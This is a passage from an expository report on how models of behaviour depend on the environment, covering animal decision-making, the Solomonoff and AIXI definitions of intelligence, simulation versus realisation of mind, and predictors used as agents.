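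This fairly answers the charge of distortion, if the equivalence holds for real neurons. (The moon's shape slightly affects its orbit, so even that description is exact only to the precision an astronomer needs.) But an exact equivalence doesn't settle what the brain does. Fermat's principle exactly describes the path of light through water, but light doesn't compare routes. Friston says the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations", and inference is only one of them.

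Van Es's complaint that models turn up everywhere has therefore had no real answer. Supporters accept the conclusion and reply that they mean very little by "model". Their position is consistent, but if stones have beliefs in this sense, we learn nothing about how brains differ from stones by discovering that brains have them. Biehl and Virgo also point out that in the original work on the principle, a thing's model comes from the dynamics of its actual environment, so the model can't differ from that environment. In their own framework, an agent can have a consistent model that doesn't match its environment, which seems essential for explaining why animals make mistakes.

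Van Es goes too far in the other direction by suggesting that organisms' internal mechanisms can't be models because they came before the social practice of science. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less because of what they had learned about the lever's pellets. What they had learned guided their behaviour without any scientific community, and it could have been false. If an experimenter had switched the lever to a harmless food without letting the rats find out, they would have kept avoiding the lever.

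## Describing intelligence when the environment cannot be written down

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a windblown beach. It leaves a crooked track as it climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon sketches the track and shows it, unlabelled, to a friend, who might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope or of a student searching for a proof. The track's shape is hard to describe, but Simon attributes its complexity to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is, can't see far, and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Another small creature with the same home might leave much the same track.

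Simon treats this as a hypothesis that someone could test by giving an imaginary ant a few simple properties and seeing whether they explain a real ant's behaviour on this beach and similar ones. He imagines a machine the size of an ant, with similar legs and senses, that tries to climb steep slopes at an angle and goes round anything it can't cross. The hypothesis could be true even though an ant's cells are very complicated.

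He then makes the same claim about people, but limits it to thinking and counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. On this view, a chess master who remembers thousands of positions is simple only because those positions count as part of the environment. How much of a behaviour reflects the environment therefore depends partly on where the observer draws the boundary between it and the person.

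The beach is a problem for both kinds of model. A predictive model fitted to the turns in one ant's track mostly describes that beach and will fail on the next one. If its input also includes what lay just ahead of the ant at each turn, it may work on other beaches, but only for obstacles like those in the record, and an ant recorded on dry sand may never have met a puddle.

An optimisation model needs no record, but the modeller has to specify the possible states of the ant and the beach, the consequences of each step, how far ahead those consequences count, and the objective. Suppose the objective is to get home in the fewest steps, and the modeller maps the beach from an overhead photograph. The model will route the ant around a long dead end between two ridges, but a real ant will often walk straight in because it can't see the far end. The objective may well be right, but the modeller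 has wrongly assumed that the ant knows the layout of the beach.

### One unit of food now or two in ten seconds

A wrongly specified environment can also make a sensible choice look irrational. Suppose an animal can have one unit of food now or two units in 10 seconds, and it takes the one unit. If the larger reward is certain to arrive and the animal has nothing else to do, it has given up half of what it could have had. Researchers have described such animals as impulsive or lacking in self-control.

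Fawcett, McNamara and Houston (2011), in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, work out what an animal should do if a competitor might eat the food first or a predator might interrupt the wait. If interruptions come at a constant rate of $\alpha$ per second, the chance of getting through a delay of $D$ seconds without one is $e^{-\alpha D}$. A reward $R$ after that delay is then worth $R\,e^{-\alpha D}$ on average. With $\alpha=0.1$, the later option is worth

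$$2e^{-0.1\times10}=2e^{-1}\approx0.74$$

This is less than 1, so the animal does best to take the single unit now. More generally, it should take the smaller, sooner reward whenever

$$D_{\text{later}}-D_{\text{sooner}}>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{R_{\text{later}}}{R_{\text{sooner}}}$$

At this rate of interruption, a reward twice as large is worth an extra wait of up to 6.9 seconds. If the extra wait is 10 seconds, the sooner reward is better once the rate exceeds about 0.07 per second.

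Opportunities elsewhere could also explain the choice. If the animal could find 0.15 units per second elsewhere, it would forgo 1.5 units by waiting 10 seconds. The two units would then leave it only 0.5 ahead, so taking the single unit would be optimal even if nothing ever interrupted the wait. We can't tell from the choice alone which of these environments the animal is adapted to.

We can find out more by lengthening both waits by the same amount. In the table, $\gamma$ is the rate at which the animal could gain food elsewhere.

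| The animal's situation | What it should maximise | Effect of lengthening both waits |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice, with interruptions and no other food | $Re^{-\alpha D}$ | none |
| A single choice, with interruptions and other food to find | $Re^{-\alpha D}-\gamma D$ | may switch from later to sooner |
| The same choice over and over | $Re^{-\alpha D}/D$ | may switch from sooner to later |

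For example, suppose a choice between one unit after 1 second and two units after 11 seconds is repeated without interruptions. The sooner option yields 1 unit per second and the later one yields 0.18. If both waits are 20 seconds longer, the rates are 0.048 and 0.065, so the later option is better.

Pigeons, rats and people sometimes switch to the later reward when both waits get longer. Of the three situations, only repeated choice predicts this. But as Fawcett and colleagues note, animals also take the sooner reward when waiting would earn them more in the long run, which a model that maximises the long-run rate of reward doesn't explain. They doubt that animals often face this kind of choice in nature, and suggest looking for rules that work well in realistic surroundings, then asking what those rules do in the laboratory.

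The interruption rate also needs separate evidence. A rate of 0.1 per second is high, since it means one interruption every 10 seconds on average. A modeller who picks that number because it makes the choice optimal is doing what Gould and Lewontin criticised. Counting how often competitors and predators interrupt the species while it feeds would make the explanation much more convincing.

### The environment that shaped the rule

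In most laboratories nothing interrupts the wait, so this explanation also requires the animal to use a rule that evolved elsewhere. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) argues that many apparent errors arise this way. Natural conditions vary, but they tend to resemble the conditions shortly before. Simple models and experiments often leave out this pattern, although it can change which behaviour is best.

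In one of their examples, an animal has to survive for some time before it can breed and doesn't know how many predators are about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has to survive for 20 days and dangerous and safe conditions are equally likely. A bold animal survives a dangerous day with probability 0.70 and a safe day with probability 0.99. A cautious animal survives a dangerous day with probability 0.80, but a safe day with probability 0.98, because it gets less food when it hides.

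Averaged over both conditions, a cautious animal has an 89% chance of surviving any one day, compared with 84.5% for a bold one. If conditions change at random from day to day, caution is also better over the whole period, with a 9.7% chance of survival against 3.4%. But suppose that conditions stay the same for all 20 days. The chances are then

$$\text{bold: }\tfrac12\left(0.70^{20}+0.99^{20}\right)\approx41\%\qquad\text{cautious: }\tfrac12\left(0.80^{20}+0.98^{20}\right)\approx34\%$$

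In dangerous conditions both animals almost certainly die, so only their performance in safe conditions matters. An observer who measured the average danger correctly, but assumed that each day's danger was independent of the last, would call the bold animal too optimistic.

A similar argument may explain why honeybees used to a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only had the weaker one. Where conditions fluctuate, past food is evidence about what else might be available soon. The laboratory removes that connection, but the bees still follow a rule that depends on it.

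Fawcett and colleagues describe their method as a form of reverse engineering, in which they start with an apparent bias and look for the least environmental complexity that would predict it. This makes it easy to find an explanation for anything, and they acknowledge that finding one doesn't rule out others. Evolution may also have left a bias in place because it does very little harm. They therefore want models to predict which species should show a bias most strongly. Experimenters have found reactions like the bees' in starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, chickens or pigeons. If the explanation is right, such biases should generally be stronger in species that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as nectar, than in grazers. To test this properly, researchers need measurements of how much conditions vary for each species, which they mostly lack.

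### What the animal can respond to

Even a perfectly measured environment may be the wrong one to put in the model, because an animal responds to only part of it. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth distinguishes the environment an outside observer sees from the animal's *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the cues to which an organism can respond. Konrad Lorenz, for instance, grouped several of a mother duck's behaviours together as parenting, but later found that a different stimulus triggers each one. An observer sees that these behaviours all involve the same duckling, but nothing in the duck need correspond to "parenting".

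Seth also mentions how cricketers catch a ball. A fielder who watches the ball and runs so that the tangent of the angle of gaze rises at a constant rate will reach it before it lands. To an observer, though, the fielder seems to be solving a problem about speed, gravity and the landing point.

To see why this works, ignore air resistance and put the fielder exactly where the ball will come down. The ball flies for $T$ seconds at horizontal speed $v$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. After $t$ seconds it is $v(T-t)$ away and $\tfrac12 g\,t(T-t)$ high, so the tangent of the angle is

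$$\tan\theta=\frac{\tfrac12 g\,t(T-t)}{v(T-t)}=\frac{g}{2v}\,t$$

The tangent rises steadily with time. If the fielder stands too close, the tangent rises faster and faster and the ball passes overhead. If the fielder stands too far back, the rise slows down. The fielder can therefore correct the error without knowing $g$, $v$ or $T$.

An optimisation model based on the landing point and a predictive model based on the angle would both put the fielder in the right place. Their predictions should differ if a screen hid the ball after the first second. A fielder who had worked out the landing point could keep running towards it, but one who relied on the angle would no longer have the information needed to choose where to run.

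### Averaging over every computable environment

Biologists can measure flowers and predators, and work out which cues an animal detects. Describing the environment is much harder for a general claim about intelligence, because people often call a system intelligent for coping with surroundings that nobody listed in advance. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including the ability to maximise rewards and the ability to predict. Chen favours prediction, but concedes that predictive ability alone doesn't explain how a system benefits from its predictions, and so adds the ability to benefit from them. A definition based on reward already includes the benefit, but someone still has to specify the environments in which the system earns the reward.

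Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's answer, published in 2007, was to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their measure builds on *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The method starts with a fixed programming language, the *reference language*, and considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. As in the general version of Orseau and colleagues' method, a program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The total weight of a sequence $x$ is

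$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The predicted probability of a continuation is the weight of the programs that produce it divided by the total weight of the programs that fit the data. For example, suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 010101 followed by ones. The shorter program has $2^6=64$ times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is $64/65$, or about 98%.

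This method learns any computable sequence with a limited number of mistakes. If an $\ell$-bit program generates the sequence, $M$ never falls below $2^{-\ell}$, because that program always fits. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability below one half, $M$ falls by more than half, so this can happen at most $\ell$ times. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print another digit.

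Hutter combined this kind of prediction with optimisation in a theoretical agent called *AIXI*. AIXI uses a mixture of all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. As its history grows, environments that don't fit that history lose weight. AIXI receives rewards as part of its input and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It therefore needs no description of its particular environment, but it can't be computed.

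Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same weights to score any policy $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. A policy scores well if it gets high reward in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference language as the measure.

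### The same agents in another language

That condition about the language matters because the choice of language can change which agent has the higher weighted score. Suppose that agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.7. In one language, the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 and 3 bits long, so the weights are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac18$. In another language, the lengths, and so the weights, are swapped.

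| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac18$ | $0.45+0.025=0.475$ | $0.25+0.0875=0.3375$ |
| $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac12$ | $0.1125+0.1=0.2125$ | $0.0625+0.35=0.4125$ |

A is more intelligent in the first language and B in the second, although neither agent has changed.

For pure prediction, the choice of language matters less. A program that translates one language into the other has some fixed length $c$, so switching languages adds at most $c$ to the number of times the method can assign the correct digit a probability below one half. The next digit also arrives whatever the method predicted, so the method can always learn from its mistakes.

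An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Jan Leike and Hutter used this difference in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) to construct languages that make AIXI behave badly. Suppose a language makes it easy to describe worlds that stop giving rewards for ever once the agent departs from some fixed policy. Suppose also that AIXI starts with 99% of its belief in such worlds, that the fixed policy earns 0.1 per step, and that no policy can earn more than 1. AIXI can expect at most $0.01\times1=0.01$ per step if it departs from the policy, so it keeps to the policy. While it does, worlds with and without the punishment return the same inputs, so its belief stays at 99% and it could follow a very poor policy for ever.

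Michael Timothy Bennett's *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains that AIXI need not be the most intelligent agent if its language differs from the one used to measure intelligence. Leike and Hutter showed that another apparent guarantee, that no agent does better than AIXI in one environment and at least as well in all the others, holds for every policy when the class of environments contains all computable ones. This is because for any policy, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes departures from it.

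One reply is to require an ordinary programming language, which wouldn't make such strange worlds especially easy to describe. This would probably exclude the worst cases, but it wouldn't settle the comparison between A and B, because there are many ordinary languages and nobody has shown that any one of them is right.

Another reply is to change the agent. In 2016, Leike, Hutter and two colleagues studied an agent that picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Because it sometimes tests environments it considers unlikely, it can escape false beliefs like those about punishment. They proved that its expected performance eventually approaches the best possible from whatever situation it has reached. This guarantee still holds if the agent has walked off a cliff while exploring, when even the best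 possible performance may be poor.

Bennett replaces simplicity with *weakness*. A rule is weaker than another if it can be used to complete a wider range of tasks. "Press only when the light is on or the buzzer sounds" takes longer to write than "press only when the light is on", but it is weaker because it permits pressing in more situations. Bennett reports that choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples generalised substantially better in his experiments than choosing the shortest. He also restricts the rules to combinations of finitely many basic statements, so that a computer can compare them. But the ranking could change with a different set of basic statements. Bennett answers that the agent's physical machinery determines the set. That may be right for a particular body, and it makes the choice of statements something one could investigate, but it doesn't provide a single scale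 for comparing agents with different bodies.

### Agents inside their environment

Bennett's more basic objection is that AIXI sits outside the world it acts on. It sends out actions and receives inputs, like someone playing a video game, and nothing in the game can alter the player. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term *embedded agent* for an agent that is part of its environment, as every real agent is.

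Simon mentions Grey Walter's electromechanical "turtle", which explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge. If we model the turtle as a controller that receives readings and sends commands to its wheels, the battery belongs to the environment. But the controller runs on that battery. The longer it spends choosing a route, the less charge it has left to follow the route, and if the battery runs out, it can't make another decision. The usual formula assumes that calculation uses no resources and that the agent will still be running to act on the next input.

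Adding the charge to the list of states is probably enough for a turtle. AIXI has a deeper problem, because it considers only computable environments and a world that contained AIXI would not be computable. The true world would therefore be missing from its list, and the limit on the mistakes of Solomonoff's method depends on the true program being there. AIXI would also have no reason to protect the hardware it ran on, because none of its models would connect damage to that hardware with the end of its calculations.

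A computable agent has a similar difficulty, since it generally can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. It has to leave things out, and some of them may affect how it works. An optimisation model that cleanly separates the agent from its environment therefore suits a chess program better than a machine that can rewrite its own code, because no move on the board changes how the chess program evaluates the next one.

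### Evolving the behaviour in a simulation

A researcher can simulate an environment and let behaviour evolve in it instead of calculating the best behaviour. Huse, Strand and Giske did this in *Implementing behaviour in individual-based models using neural networks and genetic algorithms*, using simulated animals that each carried a string of numbers. The numbers set the weights of a small neural network, which turned information about the surroundings into a choice of where to go. Animals that did well passed on their strings, with some mixing and random changes.

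The researchers checked the method on three problems that others had already solved or that they could solve themselves. In one, an animal had to survive 19 time steps by choosing among three patches. One patch was safe but had no food. Another had a 0.4% risk of predation per step and a 40% chance of finding 3 units of food. The last had a 2% risk and a 60% chance of finding 5 units. Each step used one unit of energy, and the animal starved if its reserves fell too low. The researchers ran populations of 2,000 animals for 1,000 generations.

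The evolved networks made the optimal choice in 96.8% of cases and achieved more than 99% of the best possible survival. The survival figure is higher because some of the wrong choices did the animals almost no harm, much like Elvis's slightly early entry into the water. Selection against those choices was therefore weak.

The next problem was a game in which fish and the plankton they eat each chose between shallow and deep water. The evolved populations followed the general pattern of the known solution for every ratio of fish to plankton, but the fish were sometimes spread more evenly, and the populations tended to swing back and forth around the solution. In the last problem, a small fish moved up and down in a Norwegian fjord to balance feeding against the risk of being eaten. Its evolved route stayed close to the optimal one but also showed some swings.

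These checks are good evidence that the method can find the best behaviour in fairly simple environments. As Huse and colleagues acknowledge, however, evolution can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its near neighbours, and this is harder to detect when nobody knows the optimum. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues that most models work out what an organism must do without explaining how it makes the decision. The networks have an advantage over such models because, in the fjord, the network received cues that a fish could plausibly detect, such as how far it could see, instead of a finished calculation of risk and benefit. This brings the model closer to the fish's own environment, although the researchers still chose the cues.

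Strand, Huse and Giske (2002), in *Artificial Evolution of Life History and Behavior*, went further and used no stated measure of success. Simulated fish of the same species, Müller's pearlside, fed, grew, spawned and died over 500 years. Strings that led to more surviving offspring became more common. In one version the young survived at fixed seasonal rates, and in the other their survival also varied at random within and between years.

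The second version matched real fish better in some respects. With fixed rates, no fish lived beyond two years, whereas real ones sometimes reach three. Observers had suggested that older fish spawn earlier in the season than first-time spawners, and this happened only with random variation. In both versions, young fish rose to feed in winter while adults stayed down, as real fish do.

The simulated fish stayed too close to the surface, however. In winter, the young spent the day at about 60 to 65 metres and the adults at about 70 to 75 metres, compared with roughly 100 and 140 metres in the fjord. When the researchers forced the simulated fish down to 150 metres, all of them starved. The researchers suspect they gave the fish the wrong eye sensitivity or too high a metabolic rate, since they had borrowed the figures for energy use from herring.

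Strand and colleagues removed the need to state an objective, but they still had to specify the light, the plankton, the predators and the fish's body. Evolution in a simulation adapts behaviour to the simulated world, including its errors. This is a good approach when an environment is too complicated for the mathematics, but only if researchers know enough about the environment to program it.

### Extending examples of success

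If nobody can write down the environment, one alternative is to start from behaviour that has already worked in it. Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a proposal published on an internet forum, defines intelligent behaviour as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of doing the right thing. It replaces the objective with Solomonoff induction. If $A$ is the record of successful behaviour and $B$ is a possible continuation, the probability that $B$ is the right thing to do is

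$$P(B\text{ is right}\mid A)=\frac{M(AB)}{M(A)}$$

This is the predicted probability that $B$ comes next. For a living thing, the examples are everything that it and its ancestors did, since all of them survived long enough to reproduce. A mammal's ancestors kept their body temperature nearly constant, so we can predict that a cold mammal will most probably shiver or find shelter, without specifying warmth as a goal or describing the weather.

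In this report's terms, ACI is a predictive model of behaviour turned into a rule for action, so it depends on the conditions in which its record was made. The record also mixes behaviour that helped with behaviour that merely did no harm, because survival is compatible with both.

A commenter on the proposal objected that ACI always looks back, has no constructive foresight, and seems to need a caretaker to decide what to teach it, when and how. If the caretaker is another machine, someone has to explain how that machine knows what to teach, and so on without end. The author replied that natural or artificial selection does the caretaker's job by filtering out behaviour that fails, and that AIXI's rewards also come from outside.

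The reply deals with the endless series of caretakers, at least for animals, because natural selection requires no knowledge. For a machine, people still have to choose the examples, and calling their choice artificial selection doesn't make it easier. The author said less about foresight. A defender could add that if the examples include animals or people planning, the shortest program that reproduces them may itself contain a planner, which could then work out what to do in a new situation. Training did produce something like this in the Sokoban network, which had no built-in planning. But such a planner would pursue whatever the examples had in common, and where the record could continue in two ways, the choice between them depends on the reference language. ACI therefore avoids specifying an environment, but it still depends on an arbitrary language and cannot be computed exactly.

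### Stating the class of environments

A more modest alternative is to say in which environments the description is supposed to hold. Agents A and B can then be compared without a universal weighting. If the first environment makes up a share $w$ of the cases that matter, A does better when

$$0.9w+0.2(1-w)>0.5w+0.7(1-w)\quad\Rightarrow\quad w>\tfrac59$$

A is therefore the better choice if more than about 56% of the cases are of the first kind, and B is better if fewer are. Someone who knows how often each environment occurs can choose between them, and anyone else can at least see that the choice depends on those frequencies, which a single total would not show.

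Specifying a class of environments also makes possible some guarantees that fail across the class of all computable environments. For example, the proof that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices assumed a finite environment whose state the agent could see completely. An agent can also test its beliefs safely if no mistake is permanent in any environment in the class, a condition that excludes the punishing worlds that trapped AIXI. Simon also limited his hypothesis to a class of environments, the given beach and similar ones.

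Such a description does not cover anything outside the class of environments. For a person or a general-purpose machine, the class will also leave out much of what people mean by intelligence. Whoever defines the class can favour a particular system, just as a modeller can choose an interruption rate that makes an impatient animal look optimal. To limit this, researchers should fix the class before anyone sees the results and score each kind of environment separately. It also helps to have someone else choose a few more environments that they consider similar. If the system does much worse in those, the description probably depended on an unstated condition.

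## When running the model produces the thing modelled

A computer simulation of a pocket calculator can do real addition. If we enter 7 + 5 on the simulated keypad, the screen shows 12, and we could use it to do our accounts. A simulation of a storm may be equally accurate, but it doesn't make anything wet, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The storm simulation contains only numbers that represent water, and making something wet requires actual water. Addition requires only the right relations between the keys, the display and the steps that connect them, and the running program has those relations just as a plastic calculator does.

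This suggests that running a model produces a property of the thing modelled if the property is a pattern of inputs, outputs and internal steps, and the running model has that pattern. The running model is then a *realisation* of the property. For example, a simulated thermostat connected to a sensor and heater regulates the temperature of a real room, even though it has no metal strip that bends.

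Some properties, such as regulating a room's temperature, require only that a system produce the right outputs for its inputs. Others, such as searching for a chess move, also require particular internal steps, so a program that always plays the same moves as a searching program may not be searching.

### Fire, digestion and understanding

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, makes the criterion more precise. Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. A property is an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as stretching the system or swapping a part for another that does the same job. Flying is not an invariant, because an aeroplane keeps its causal topology on the ground. Digestion is not one either, because if we gradually replaced the parts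 of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same way, eventually nothing would break down the food. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are invariants, apart from those that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge.

An observer who may choose any decoding can find computations almost anywhere, so this criterion could rule out almost nothing. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that we can match the successive states of nearly any object over a given period to the successive states of a program. Chalmers replies that a program also fixes what would have happened from states that did not occur in that period. To count as adding 7 and 5, a wall would also have to give 13 if the first number were 8, and nothing about the wall ensures that. Whether a running model is a realisation therefore depends partly on how it would respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

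In the 1980 paper that introduced his Chinese room, John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, just as simulating a fire isn't enough to burn down a neighbourhood. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle granted that his desk adding machine can calculate, but denied that its symbols mean anything to it. He thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, much as lactation depends on a particular biochemistry.

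Searle's comparison with fire doesn't help his case much, because it assumes that understanding is like burning and unlike adding. His Chinese room argument is stronger, but many critics answer that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Dennett objected that a brain produces control of a body, which a program could also provide, rather than a substance like milk.

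People can also agree on what a program does but disagree about whether anything in it is alive. Researchers in artificial life write programs whose digital creatures copy themselves, compete and evolve. In 1989, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished simulations, which represent a function in symbols, from realisations, which are material things that carry it out. His *The Physics of Symbols* describes artificial life as a school that disregards elementary physical laws altogether. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, treats metabolism as a defining criterion of life and distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". The weakest would allow a creature inside a program to be alive. The strictest requires a fairly complex budget of energy exchanges, which rules out such creatures even if they simulate a metabolism.

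### Why consciousness is a harder case

Chalmers separates *psychological* properties, which are defined by their causal role, from *phenomenal* ones, which concern how a mental state feels. Learning is a psychological property, so a program learns if its experience changes its later behaviour in the right way, and there seems to be no further question about whether it really learns.

Chalmers argues by contradiction that a silicon copy with the same causal topology as a brain must have the same experiences. Suppose the brain experienced red where the copy experienced blue. If we turned the brain into the copy by replacing a few neurons at a time, then somewhere along the way two systems would differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet differ in experience. We could install both versions of the part that differs in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change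 the experience from red to blue and back, but the person couldn't notice or mention the change, because both circuits affect the rest of the system in exactly the same way. Chalmers finds this absurd and so rejects the supposition that the experiences differ.

The argument assumes that noticing is a causal role. Someone who thinks the material matters, as Searle does, could accept that an experience might change while every judgement about it stayed the same. That would be strange but not contradictory. Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, treats the idea of a conscious computer as equivalent to the idea that human consciousness results from computation in the brain, and reports that some scientists and philosophers find the idea beautiful. Behavioural experiments couldn't decide the matter, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

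### A machine that looks up every reply

Intelligence is easier to argue about, because most people agree that behaviour is at least evidence of it. If intelligence consisted only in inputs and outputs, any model that matched an intelligent person's responses would be intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to argue against this view of intelligence. He first states the view as favourably as he can, as the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

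Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always responds sensibly. To keep that person's personality consistent, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the machine receives a remark, it finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

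An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sentences can then go $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the machine stores only one reply to each remark, 50 remarks lead to $10^{750}$ branches. Block answers that a claim about the nature of intelligence must hold for every possible machine, including those we can't build. To the complaint that his machine only works for tests of a fixed length, he replies that human lives are also finite.

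Dennett proposed an amendment requiring the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block regards this as a concession because it places a condition on the internal process. He also thinks some version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also only postpone it.

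Block seems right that matching behaviour doesn't by itself amount to intelligence. His conclusion is fairly modest, since he allows that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent and excludes only processing that is too simple. He admits he can't say exactly how much richer the processing must be, or in what way. But the size of the lookup table matters when judging a real machine, because a system with far less memory must use regularities in language and the world to reply sensibly to remarks nobody anticipated. Good behaviour over a wide range of new inputs is therefore strong evidence against a lookup table, though it doesn't show what the system does instead.

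Block also describes a harder case, a robot whose computer uses a complete theory of your psychology to work out what you would say. He doubts that the robot thinks, since it only manipulates descriptions of your thoughts. Chalmers would presumably ask whether the parts of the program affect one another as the parts of your mind do. Block gives a similar test in a note. He says some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and others aren't because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours.

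### Letting a predictor act

A predictive model of behaviour starts to act when a program carries out its predictions. The program either samples an action from the model's probabilities or takes the most probable one. It then adds the action and the environment's new input to the history, and repeats the cycle. A program that predicts when a thermostat will heat becomes a thermostat once we connect its prediction to the heater's switch. Maia plays chess and Centaur takes part in experiments in this way.

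When the model is run, its own mistakes determine which situations it faces next. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an action that leads to a situation absent from the record, and that the model can't return from it. The probability that the model is still in familiar situations after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$, even though it scores very well on recorded histories.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues described a less obvious problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic only after a positive test, and the record leaves out the test result, a prescription in that record is good evidence of infection. A model trained on such records and run on its own output may generate "antibiotic" itself. That prescription isn't evidence of infection, because no one did a test, but the model will still predict the next steps as if the patient were infected. To avoid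 this, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions and draw conclusions only from how the environment responds.

### Conditioning on success

A predictor can also do the work of an optimiser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record contains equally many presses of levers A and B, and that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 30%. Instead of asking which lever came next, we ask which lever was pressed, given that the press succeeded:

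$$P(A\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

A system that draws its actions from this distribution chooses the better lever 75% of the time, although nobody told it to maximise anything. If we condition on two successes in a row with the same lever, this rises to 90%, and with three, to 96%. The result also depends on the starting record. If only 10% of the recorded presses were on A, conditioning on one success gives A a probability of only 25%.

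Researchers call the general method *control as inference*. It introduces an artificial event, "optimal", whose probability after action $a$ is $e^{r(a)}$, where the reward $r$ is on a scale that never rises above zero. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(a\mid\text{optimal})=\frac{P(a)\,e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{a'}P(a')\,e^{r(a')}}$$

The lever example is the special case where the reward is the logarithm of the chance of success. When $P(a)$ is the same for every action, the formula gives the same kind of policy that MacDermott and colleagues use to model an imperfect agent. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that a generalised form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact inference of this kind when the environment is deterministic, and to variational inference, an approximate method, when chance is involved.

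When rewards depend on chance, plain conditioning can favour the worse option, because good luck also explains success. Suppose A always earns 1, while B earns 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. A has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.75. But the average of $e^r$ is 2.72 for A and $0.25e^3+0.75\approx5.77$ for B, so under plain conditioning B is chosen 68% of the time. (Subtracting 3 from every reward, to keep them at or below zero, leaves this percentage unchanged.) The variational version keeps the environment's odds fixed and compares average rewards, so A is chosen 56% of the time.

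These calculations also assume the odds are known, whereas reinforcement learning is the problem of controlling an unknown system. A system that has rarely pressed B needs a reason to try it again, and conditioning on past successes doesn't provide one. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) modifies the framework to handle the statistical side of the problem.

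### Chess without search

Conversely, an optimiser's recorded judgements can train a predictor. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the evaluations.

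The largest networks had up to 270 million parameters. Without explicit search, they reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, and solved puzzles rated up to 2867. Fast games probably inflate the blitz rating, because human opponents have little time to calculate. But the networks aren't lookup tables, since even the largest has only one parameter for about every 56 evaluations in the data, and they play well on boards outside that data.

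Running this network therefore produces strong chess play, which requires only good moves, but not Stockfish's search. The network is still partly an optimiser, because it predicts the value of each legal move and plays the highest, comparing options by an objective even though it looks no further along any line. Finding out whether more happens between its layers would take the kind of experiment that Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela.

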